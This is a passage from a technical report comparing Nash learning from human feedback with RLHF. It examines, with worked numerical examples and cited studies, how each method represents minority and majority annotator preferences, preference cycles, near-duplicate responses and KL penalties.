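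Suppose 51 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. Now suppose we add B′, a paraphrase of B. 49 annotators rank A above both versions, 49 rank it below both, and 2 rank B′ first, then A, then B. Of the 98 who rank the two versions next to each other, 51 prefer B to B′. The majority preferences now form a cycle, with 51 annotators preferring A to B, 51 preferring B to B′, and 51 preferring B′ to A. Because the three margins are equal, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. Adding a paraphrase that 98 annotators rank next to the original has lowered A's probability from 1 to 1/3.

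The same construction works for any lead, however small. A KL penalty reduces the effect but does not remove it. If τ is 0.008 and the reference policy gives half its probability to A and splits the other half evenly between B and B′ once both are available, A's probability falls from 78% to 44%.

Near-duplicates are most likely to disturb the strategy when two good answers are almost equally popular. If A had led B by 60 to 40, a paraphrase whose win rate against A was within two points of B's would still have lost to A, and A would have kept all the probability.

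*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives some evidence from human votes. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters that must be removed so that all the rest rank them side by side. In the example with B and B′, that share is 2%. Delemazure studies three voting rules that ignore exact clones, including instant-runoff voting, and proves that with four or more candidates, approximate clones can affect each of them, however small the share. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and mini-jury deliberations, removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often the closer the two were to being exact clones. The pattern was stronger for rules that ignore exact clones. Maximal lotteries may behave similarly, but unlike the rules Delemazure studies, they can choose winners by chance.

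*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, proves a stronger guarantee for a robust version of them. Adding a "weaker clone", a model that is indistinguishable from an existing one or strictly inferior to it, doesn't affect the result. This guarantee doesn't cover B′, because B′ does slightly better than B against A. It wouldn't cover many paraphrases either, since a change of wording can gain a few annotators in one comparison and lose a few in another.

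Reward models can be fitted in a way that limits the effect of near-duplicate responses, a safeguard that a plain maximal lottery lacks. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response when fitting the scores. The weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to that response than to any other in the data. Paraphrases lie close together and split the weight of their region, so adding another provably has little effect on the scores, provided that preferences change gradually between similar responses. The developer must choose how to measure similarity, and a measure that places "take the medicine" close to "do not take the medicine" would treat opposite answers as near-duplicates.

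## The case that the equilibrium is still majority rule

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the policy answers A with probability p and its opponent answers A with probability q, the policy's win rate is

1/2 + 0.1 · (p − q)

Raising p increases the policy's win rate whatever the opponent does, so without a KL penalty the policy always answers A. With a 51/49 split, the 0.1 becomes 0.01 and the best p is still 1, so the size of the majority affects how often the policy wins but not what it answers. Likewise, with more responses, a Condorcet winner takes all the probability however narrow its leads are.

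*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward maximization also gives A every time. So switching to NLHF doesn't help the minority on a question with two sides.

A KL penalty can keep some probability on the minority's answer, but how much depends on the penalty weight τ and the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and τ is 0.25, the equilibrium policy happens to come close to the annotators' shares, answering A 60% of the time for a 60/40 split and 51% for a 51/49 split. If the reference policy answers A 90% of the time, the same τ raises A to 93% in the 60/40 case. With an even reference policy and the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, B's probability in the 60/40 case is about four in a million.

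A Condorcet winner can also be the favourite of only a small minority. Kim and colleagues prove that neither NLHF nor reward maximization guarantees a group any fixed fraction of its population share, using an example that works for any number of groups. Suppose ten groups each favour a different response and are indifferent among the other nine. One group has 11% of the population, one has 9%, and the other eight have 10% each. If indifferent people split evenly, the largest group's response beats the smallest group's by 51 to 49 and each of the others by 50.5 to 49.5. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives the largest group's response, even though 89% of people prefer another.

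### Mixtures that do not follow group size

Advocates of NLHF can point out that the equilibrium mixes responses when preferences form a cycle, but the probabilities it assigns can differ greatly from the sizes of the groups. In an example from Munos and colleagues with three types of annotator, a parameter e sets the size of each type. The equilibrium gives y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + e/2 each, and y3 the rest. The table shows the results for e = 0.1 and e = 0.3.

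| | Share of annotators, e = 0.1 | Probability of their favourite, e = 0.1 | Share of annotators, e = 0.3 | Probability of their favourite, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, favours y2 | 23.3% | 38.3% | 3.3% | 48.3% |
| Type 2, favours y1 | 38.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Type 3, favours y3 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 48.3% | 3.3% |

When e is 0.3, a group of 3.3% sees its favourite answer almost half the time, while a group of 48.3% sees its favourite once in thirty answers.

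This happens because a response's weight depends on the margin between the other two. Only type 1 has a preference between y1 and y2, so y2's lead over y1 is proportional to type 1's share of the population. That lead determines y3's weight, which equals type 1's share. Type 1 ranks y3 second, and the same pattern holds for the other types, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it second. Munos and colleagues make their claim about diversity for values of e near zero, where all the shares are close to a third and the mismatch is barely visible.

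In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, adding ten supporters of C lowered its probability. Moving C up in existing rankings can also lower it. Kim and colleagues list maximal lotteries as violating monotonicity, the requirement that moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. In the cycle above, 30 people ranked the responses B, C, A. If ten of them had put C last instead of second, all three majorities would be 60 to 40, and C's probability would rise from a quarter to a third.

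A group can exploit this dependence on other people's margins. In another example from Kim and colleagues, with figures added for this report, 34.3% of annotators favour A, 32.3% favour B and 33.3% favour C, and everyone is indifferent between the other two responses. If everyone answers honestly, A narrowly beats both rivals and gets all the probability. If C's supporters instead always pick B over A rather than choosing at random, B beats A by a wide margin, while A still narrowly beats C and C narrowly beats B. Because C's weight depends on B's lead over A, C's probability rises from 0% to 94%. This requires a third of the annotators to coordinate, and the near-ties make the gain unusually large.

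### Changing the payoff

NLHF uses the win probability as the payoff, but a developer could use some function of it. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied games with the payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ can be any function and no two responses tie exactly. Ordinary NLHF is the case Ψ(t) = t. The table gives their conditions for three properties. Each row's condition adds to the one above, and the last two rows assume that Ψ is continuous at one half.

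| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above one half, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below it |
| Also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Also never gives a response outside the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

The condition in the top row depends only on which side of one half a preference falls, so a payoff that gave 51% and 99% the same value would meet it. Shi and colleagues regard this as robustness, because a preference model that gets the percentages wrong but the majorities right still leads to the Condorcet winner. It also means that reshaping the payoff will not help a minority as long as the developer wants majority winners to prevail. The logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1 − t)), meets all three conditions too. Under the Bradley-Terry model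 this payoff is the difference between two scores, so a game version of RLHF would favor majority winners just as NLHF does.

If Ψ stands for the distortion that a learned preference model introduces, the condition in the bottom row requires antisymmetry, meaning that the model's estimates for y over y′ and for y′ over y must add up to 1. Munos and colleagues assume this when they define the game, but Shi and colleagues report that several preference models in use, including their own, do not guarantee it.

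A preference model's bias towards whichever response comes first can make the policy mix responses even when a majority prefers one of them. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer B to A, but the model adds five percentage points to the win rate of the first response, except that it returns exactly one half when the two responses are identical. If the policy's response always comes first, A gets 54% against B, and B gets 56% against A. The policy with the best worst-case win rate then answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. This mixture comes entirely from the bias, although it looks like representation of both sides, and it favours the less popular response. Averaging the estimates from the two orders restores antisymmetry and makes B the sole answer again.

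Shi and colleagues also looked for a payoff that would make the policy match people's preferences in proportion. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their target gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so a 51/49 split between two responses produces probabilities of 51% and 49%. They prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences has this target as its unique equilibrium in every case. If a policy is the only equilibrium and gives every response some probability, it must earn the same payoff against every response its opponent could choose. With five or more responses, no smooth payoff can meet this condition for every target and still make the target the only equilibrium.

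The theorem assumes that the payoff does not depend on n, the number of possible responses. If a developer knew n, one workable payoff would be n − 1 when both players give the same response, and otherwise minus the target probability of the opponent's response divided by that of the policy's response. If the target is 60% A and 40% B, the policy gets 1 for matching its opponent, −0.67 for answering A against B, and −1.5 for answering B against A. A policy that answers A 60% of the time averages zero against either response. But nobody can count the responses a language model could write, and this game mainly rewards copying the opponent.

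The theorem covers games without a KL penalty and rules out only exact matching. Reward-based training can match preferences exactly, however, which puts NLHF at a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with a method that does this by slightly modifying the RLHF objective. This is possible because, when τ is 1 and the reference policy gives every response equal probability, the closed-form RLHF policy is exactly proportional to the exponential of the score. Where the Bradley-Terry model holds, a reward-based method can therefore give a 49% minority's preferred response 49% of the probability, while the unpenalized preference game gives it none.

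### What one comparison per person leaves out

Proportional treatment requires knowing how people's preferences divide, and pairwise data often do not show this. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. If each annotator picks the response they value more, the labels split evenly, but they would also split evenly if both responses were worth the same to everyone and annotators chose at random.

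A preference model learns a probability of 0.5 in both cases, so the game treats an intense conflict as if it didn't matter. The two responses have the same average value, but someone who cares about how benefits are distributed would prefer the one that everybody likes moderately. Nash welfare, a measure that reflects this preference, multiplies people's utilities together. For one person from each half, the product is 4 for the widely liked response and 3 for the divisive one.

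A second comparison from each person can separate the two populations. If a developer asked everyone the same question twice, indifferent people would repeat their answer only half the time, while people with firm views would nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report two research teams' findings that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of voter in a population and their shares. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also provide this information, and the time they take to decide can give clues about how strongly they feel. Pooling all labels into one win rate per pair discards the links between a person's answers, even if the developer collected them.

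The problem gets worse with more responses. Kim and colleagues describe a population in which half the people rank one response first and the other half rank it last, while every pair of responses splits evenly. Because the pairwise data don't distinguish between the responses, the safest policy gives them all equal probability. With ten responses, half the population then sees its favourite only a tenth of the time. So no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses.

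### A winner that minorities can accept

In reply to some of these objections, defenders of the equilibrium can fairly point out that an option that beats every rival head-to-head is often a sensible compromise, and that a minority may prefer a reliable second choice to a lottery. Two populations from Kim and colleagues, relabelled here, show when this reply holds.

| Ranking | Population one | Population two |
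|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | One third | Two thirds |
| B, A, C | One third | None |
| C, A, B | One third | None |
| C, B, A | None | One third |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always answers A.

In population one, always answering A is hard to fault. Everybody ranks A first or second, whereas giving each response a third of the probability would give every person their last choice a third of the time. In population two, always answering A gives a third of the people their last choice every time. The pairwise shares are the same in both populations, so neither the preference model nor the developer can use them to distinguish the two.

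The reply also gives little reason to prefer NLHF to RLHF. A has the highest Borda score in these populations, so reward maximization would choose it too. When the two methods choose different responses, reward maximization can be the one that picks the compromise, as it did with B in the 60/40 electorate with three responses.

### Probabilities in proportion to first choices

Random dictatorship, which picks a random person's favourite response, represents first choices exactly. But it requires knowing each person's favourite, which pairwise shares do not determine, as the two populations above show. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the largest share of people who could rank each response first, given the data.

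The estimate, u, is a response's lowest win rate against any rival. Someone whose favourite is A picks A in every comparison that includes it, so if A wins only 30% of comparisons with some rival, at most 30% of people can have A as their favourite. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its u. In the 60/40 electorate, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy reproduces the 60/40 split exactly. The table compares the method with the equilibrium, both without a KL penalty, and lists percentages in the order A, B, C.

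| Electorate | People whose favourite it is | Equilibrium policy | Policy of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 electorate | 60, 40, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 40, 0 |
| Cycle of 100 annotators | 30, 30, 40 | 25, 50, 25 | 27, 36, 36 |
| Population one | 33, 33, 33 | 100, 0, 0 | 50, 25, 25 |
| Population two | 67, 0, 33 | 100, 0, 0 | 50, 25, 25 |

Every response is guaranteed at least 1/U of its supporters' share, where U is the sum of all the values of u. For populations one and two, U is 4/3, so each group's favourite gets at least three quarters of the group's share whichever population is the real one. A developer can check how strong the guarantee is by computing U from the comparisons. The guarantee assumes that people have strict rankings, which rules out the types in Munos and colleagues' example. It also covers only first choices, so being many people's second choice doesn't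 guarantee a compromise any share.

The method also limits manipulation. A group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, and the limit is usually lower. In the earlier example, C's supporters raised C's probability from 0% to 94% under the equilibrium by answering falsely. Under this method, the same false answers would raise it only from 33% to 37%.

These gains require giving up Condorcet consistency. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always give a Condorcet winner all the probability. Two responses are enough to prove this. If 60% of people prefer A and the rest prefer B, the first requirement gives B some probability and the second gives it none. In the compromise they offer, raising a parameter, β, shifts probability towards the responses with the highest u. In the 60/40 electorate, A's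 probability rises from 60% when β is 0 to 90% when β is about 9, and approaches 100% as β grows further.

Duplicates are a more serious weakness for text. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and an exact copy of B is added, with annotators choosing between the copies at random. Each copy wins 40% against A, so the policy gives A 43% and the two copies 57% between them. More copies would push A towards zero. Matching probabilities to exponentials of scores has the same flaw, but exact copies don't affect the equilibrium. A developer who wants proportional answers from a language model must therefore decide which texts count as the same answer.

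Kim and colleagues tested their method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. To measure how proportionally a method served the worst-served group, they divided each film's probability of being chosen by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. RLHF and NLHF both scored 0, with win rates of 77.8% and 77.1% against a film chosen at random. With β at 0, their own method scored 0.49 but won only 59.9% of the time. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. In this test, NLHF was much harder to manipulate than RLHF but represented minorities no better.

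They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on three tasks and compared the results with DPO. One task used ten colours and 1,000 simulated people. In the other two, simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population wanted answers for different levels of expertise or in different tones. Win rates are against the original model.

| Task | Win rate, Kim and colleagues (β = 0) | Proportionality | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality |
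|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Tone | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The improvement is clear for tone and negligible for expertise. With colours, the worst-served group still saw its favourite colour less than a tenth as often as its size would warrant. GPT-4.1 sorted the written answers into groups in the last two tasks, which Kim and colleagues say added noise. They present the results as initial evidence that the method scales, and did not train a Nash policy on these tasks.

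### An ensemble of reward functions

A developer can also represent disagreement before training any policy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y′, the total weight of the functions that score y above y′ equals the share of annotators who prefer y. For the 60/40 electorate, an ensemble would be perfectly calibrated if it gave weight 0.6 to a function that ranks the responses A, B, C and weight 0.4 to one that ranks them B, C, A.

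Developers can then train a separate policy with each function. A system could show users answers from several policies, pick the policy that suits a particular user, or draw one at random according to the weights. With random draws, the 60/40 electorate would get A 60% of the time and B 40%.

The ensemble can be small. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people and weight them equally. If a share p of the population prefers y in some pair, the expected squared error for that pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error is at most ten percentage points, however large the population. Finding a good ensemble is harder, because developers see only comparisons. The paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated one is intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known win rates.

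Calibration also does not recover the real groups, because populations one and two are both perfectly calibrated to the same pairwise data and training could find either. Drawing from the first would give B a third of the time, while drawing from the second would never give it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle such questions about larger sets of responses.

They also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limit on how much calibration worsens. This is meant to exclude extreme views that most annotators would reject. But a small minority with unusual preferences also disagrees with most people, and the disagreement score alone does not distinguish it from a harmful outlier.

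In practice, they train the reward functions one at a time. They fit the first to the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, not just the majority's choice. They fit each later function to the remaining errors, then refit the weights. The method needs several annotators per comparison but no information about their identities or groups.

Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of up to eight reward functions from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. They compared the ensembles with the lowest possible error for a single reward function that picks a winner in each pair. Such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60/40 pair, because it must treat the split as 100/0. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions had lower error on unseen prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six.

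Beating the best single function is more impressive on some datasets than on others. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any ranking and its exact reverse is useless, because it predicts an even split on every pair. Algebra shows that it still beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating a single function there proves little. The result is more informative for PersonalLLM (76%) and the Reddit summarization data (84%).

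To check that the functions represented different preferences, Halpern and colleagues used each one to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably, though least for Reddit summaries. The researchers used each function's top-ranked responses instead of training a separate policy for each function, so the experiments do not measure how often a minority's preferred answer would reach users.

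## Whether real preferences form cycles and trained models mix their answers

Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives a single response whenever one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), so it can represent a minority only on prompts that have no such winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all prompts lack a Condorcet winner if the number of possible responses is large. It concludes that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without any regularization.

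### A random model of preferences

In the model, each of m annotators ranks n responses. The simplest version, called impartial culture, makes every ranking equally likely. The more general Luce model gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 · 2/3, or one third. All annotators have the same weights but draw their rankings independently.

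If three annotators each rank three responses and all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. The chance of a cycle rises quickly with more responses, because 100 responses contain 161,700 groups of three. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, the probability of having no cycle falls at least exponentially as the number of responses grows. Their proof for the Luce model requires all weights to stay between two fixed positive limits.

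Liu and colleagues count a reward model as capturing preferences only if it scores the majority's choice higher in every pair, which a single cycle makes impossible. But the cycle may involve only responses that neither training method would produce. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth.

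Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, the unpenalized equilibrium is a mixed strategy exactly when there is no Condorcet winner (a response preferred to every other in pairwise comparisons). A preference cycle therefore doesn't make this equilibrium policy mix its answers if some response beats all the others.

As the number of responses, n, grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly than the probability of a cycle rises. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, and the rate approaches 1/n as the number of annotators grows. For three annotators with equally likely rankings, the probability of a Condorcet winner is 94% with three responses, about 26% with 100 and about 3% with 10,000. The same rate holds when one response has a much higher weight than the others, which Liu and colleagues find surprising.

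Even where the theorem implies a mixture, the mixture can leave out a large group. Liu and colleagues give a table of win rates for four responses. The equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth. Three equal-sized groups of annotators would produce these win rates if they ranked the responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One third | D, A, B, C |
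| One third | B, C, D, A |
| One third | C, A, B, D |

The equilibrium policy never answers D, which a third of the annotators rank first, and it answers A a third of the time, although nobody ranks A first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can leave out some preferences in this way.

### Small panels and large populations

The absence of majority cycles in the population as a whole weakens the model's support for NLHF. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another with probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the population's majority preferences follow the order of the weights, and the response with the highest weight is the Condorcet winner. Cycles appear in the theorem because the number of annotators stays fixed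 while the number of responses grows without limit.

Suppose a favourite response has a weight of 9 and each of its 1,000 rivals has a weight of 1, so that 90% of the population prefers the favourite to any given rival. A panel of three annotators has a 2.8% chance of preferring a given rival by majority vote, so on average 28 rivals beat the favourite. With 101 annotators, the chance that any rival beats it is negligible.

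Developers usually train a preference model on labels from many people. If preferences followed the Luce model and data were plentiful, the preference model would learn the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the unpenalized equilibrium would always be the favourite response. Liu and colleagues separately prove that RLHF and NLHF both choose that response when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Assuming impartial culture doesn't support the argument either, because the whole population then ties on every pair. Any majority in a panel, and the mixture that follows from it, would depend only on who happened to take part.

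Real populations can have preference cycles that do not come from sampling, like the one among the 100 annotators in the earlier example. Their preferences can also be structured in a way that prevents cycles, however many responses there are. Suppose the possible answers to a question run from very cautious to very blunt, and each annotator prefers answers closer to their own ideal. The median annotator's favorite answer then beats every other. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago reports that voters' preferences in partisan elections largely line up on a left-right spectrum, and that virtually all real elections have a Condorcet winner.

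Data from outside politics point in the same direction. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. We would expect this pattern if small panels cause many of the missing winners, although ties are also more common in small polls. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructed voters' preferences in seven elections and found a consistent majority ordering in six.

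These findings may not carry over to language models. Elections have few candidates, whereas responses can differ in length, tone, detail and accuracy at once. The median argument fails when preferences vary along several independent dimensions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily cycles form when there are few voters with very different priorities. It treated evaluation metrics as voters and AI models as candidates, and tried every set of three metrics from a list that included accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, at least one set produced a cycle. But cycles among three metrics that measure different things are weak evidence about majorities in a large human population.

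### What preference data can show

To observe a majority cycle directly, researchers need at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons of every pair, and enough annotators per pair to establish which response the majority prefers. Public datasets rarely have all three. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five annotators for each comparison but only two responses to each prompt, so it cannot contain a cycle. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used two other datasets of response pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to study how annotators disagree rather than whether their majorities are consistent. When Halpern and colleagues looked for data to test their ensembles of reward functions, they found that datasets with diverse annotators often have each person rate a different set of responses.

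Even a large dataset may not show whether real preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from a source that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if its score is higher. Scores put the comments in a single order, so preferences inferred from them cannot form a cycle even if the readers' real preferences do.

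Papers on Nash methods often treat it as established that human preferences are intransitive. Wu and colleagues, for example, write that people's preferences "often exhibit non-transitive patterns" and cite two earlier papers. Such statements can conflate three things: one person's inconsistent choices, cycles among labels from different people, and cycles among majorities. Only a cycle among majorities makes the unpenalized equilibrium a mixture of answers.

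Individual labels can form a misleading cycle. In the 60/40 electorate, 60% of people rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. Suppose a developer asks a different random person about each pair. The probability of a label favoring A over B is 0.6, B over C is 1, and C over A is 0.4. The three labels therefore form a cycle 24% of the time, although every person is consistent and A is the Condorcet winner.

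People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of the 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

A rough calculation shows how many apparent cycles such noise could create. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking but reports the wrong preference 20% of the time, independently for each comparison. Two judgments of the same pair then agree 68% of the time, as in the experiment, and the person's reported choices among three responses form a cycle 16% of the time. If everyone made errors at that rate, a true 60/40 split would appear as 56/44. The errors shrink the majority but don't reverse it, so enough annotators would still reveal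 the correct winner.

### Cycles in model judges

Researchers have measured cycles more thoroughly in the language-model judges that often supply the preferences for training. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and cycles were most common when the three models were similar in quality.

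GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles between 20.9% and 22.9% of the time. Independent coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so this judge was not far from choosing at random.

Some of these cycles come from bias towards whichever response appears first. Xu and colleagues found that showing judges both orders, instead of one chosen at random, reduced their measure of intransitivity by 17% to 44% for stronger judges. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions to compare 20 models, no cycles remained. But averaging can hide real cycles on individual prompts, which matters because the preference game has a separate equilibrium for each prompt.

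Researchers disagree about how to treat the cycles that remain. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as inconsistencies and tries to remove them from the data used to train judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, so its choices look incoherent only when pooled. On that view, cleaning the data could remove a real preference. But pooled rankings do not always produce a majority cycle. If a judge used the two rankings of the 60/40 electorate in those proportions, one verdict per pair would form a cycle 24% of the time, but repeated verdicts on each pair would show that A beats both rivals.

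Judging the same three responses many times, in both orders, therefore helps test whether a cycle is real. If the cycle disappears, it was sampling noise or position bias. A cycle that persists is a stable preference of the judge, and an equilibrium policy trained on that judge will mix the three responses. Only comparisons with human majorities can show whether the mixture represents people.

### Where the minority's share comes from

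Even when preferences contain no cycle, the KL penalty can leave a minority's answer some probability. Take a prompt with two possible responses, where 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the equilibrium policy answers A with probability p, then A beats a response drawn from that policy with probability 0.6 − 0.1p, and B does so with probability 0.5 − 0.1p. The difference is 0.1 whatever p is. Putting it into the formula for the penalized equilibrium gives

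log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(μ(A)/μ(B)) + 0.1/τ

where μ is the reference policy. If μ gives the two responses equal probability, its term is zero and the log-odds of A are 0.1/τ.

For RLHF, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same 60/40 split gives A a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so the policy's log-odds of answering A are 0.405/τ. The table shows how often each policy answers A.

| Penalty weight τ | Equilibrium policy | RLHF policy |
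|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.405 | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | about 100% |
| 0.01 | about 100% | about 100% |

At the same τ, the equilibrium policy gives the minority's answer much more often than RLHF does. But RLHF produces the same policy if the developer raises its penalty weight about fourfold. At a τ of 0.405, RLHF answers A 73.1% of the time, as the equilibrium policy does at 0.1. The minority's answer gets the other 26.9% because of the penalty, under either objective.

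The reference policy can also give the minority too large a share. If it answers B 90% of the time and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers B 77% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer B. A developer who sees a model give both answers can't tell from that alone whether the mix comes from the annotators' preferences or from the reference policy.

The two objectives differ slightly when the developer applies the same settings to other prompts. Suppose the penalty weights are 0.1 for NLHF and 0.405 for RLHF, so that both policies give each answer at the same rate when preferences split 60/40. When preferences split 90/10, the equilibrium policy gives the minority's answer 1.8% of the time and the RLHF policy gives it 0.4% of the time, both far below the minority's 10% share. The rates differ because the ceiling on win probabilities keeps a very large majority from counting for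 much more than a moderately large one.

No single τ makes the equilibrium policy match the annotators on every prompt. A τ of 0.25 suits a nearly even split, but a 90/10 split needs 0.18. With an even reference policy, RLHF matches every two-way split at a τ of 1, but few developers would want a penalty that strong because it would also limit improvement on prompts where one answer is simply better.

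### Preference collapse and measured diversity

At small values of τ, the RLHF column shows what Xiao and colleagues named preference collapse. Liu and colleagues describe it as the policy giving the highest-scoring response more often than people's preferences warrant, even when the reward model is correct. A 60% majority then gets its answer 98.3% of the time. The equilibrium policy also collapses once τ falls below about 0.25, so on a two-sided question NLHF only lowers the τ at which collapse begins.

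Trained models may not reach either limit. Liu and colleagues caution that their results apply to many responses and training that runs to completion. They say annotators usually compare only a few responses and developers stop training earlier, so the collapse in practice is partial. Some of the variety in a model's answers can therefore come from unfinished training rather than from the penalty or the equilibrium.

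Experiments with self-play suggest that regularization is largely what keeps answers varied. *RSPO* (2025), which compares regularization penalties for self-play training, includes an example with synthetic data in which several responses are equally good. Self-play without a penalty may settle on just one of them. This is consistent with the theory, since every policy is an equilibrium when every pair of responses ties.

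For language models, *RSPO* measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording among a model's outputs. Reverse KL, the penalty in the equations above, increased diversity the most. A forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's, gave slightly less diversity in the version tested. The choice of penalty therefore changed diversity even though training still used self-play.

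However, Self-BLEU is a weak measure of representation. A model that expressed the majority's opinion in ten different wordings could score as diverse, and one that alternated between "yes" and "no" in fixed sentences could score as repetitive. A model's answers can also vary more than its annotators' preferences. If 95% of people prefer one answer, a policy that gives it half the time represents them badly.

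*S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another way self-play can fail. When the preference oracle strongly prefers one of two responses that mean almost the same thing, the policy learns from a distinction that isn't there, and its outputs degenerate. The paper proposes adjusting the training signal when responses are similar in meaning and pushing their internal representations apart. It proves that the adjusted preferences still define a constant-sum game. But an equilibrium need not protect minorities any better, because a clear 60/40 disagreement between two different answers still has a majority winner.

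No published study appears to compare the answers of an NLHF-trained language model with the proportions of real annotators who favour each answer. The closest evidence comes from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who trained a small model by self-play on the three-colour cycle, using simulated people. Kim and colleagues measured proportionality in language tasks, but not for a Nash policy.

Such a study would need prompts for which a large sample of people had chosen among the same few answers, including some prompts with a Condorcet winner and some with a stable cycle. Researchers could then train NLHF and RLHF policies from the same reference policy, sample each many times, and sort the outputs by the opinion they express. They could repeat the training with a smaller penalty weight τ to test whether any mixture comes from the penalty or from a cycle. If a minority's share depends on the penalty,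 it should shrink towards zero. In the cycle of 100 annotators, the equilibrium should stay close to 25%, 50% and 25% however small the penalty becomes.

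## How well the equilibrium serves users on average and group by group

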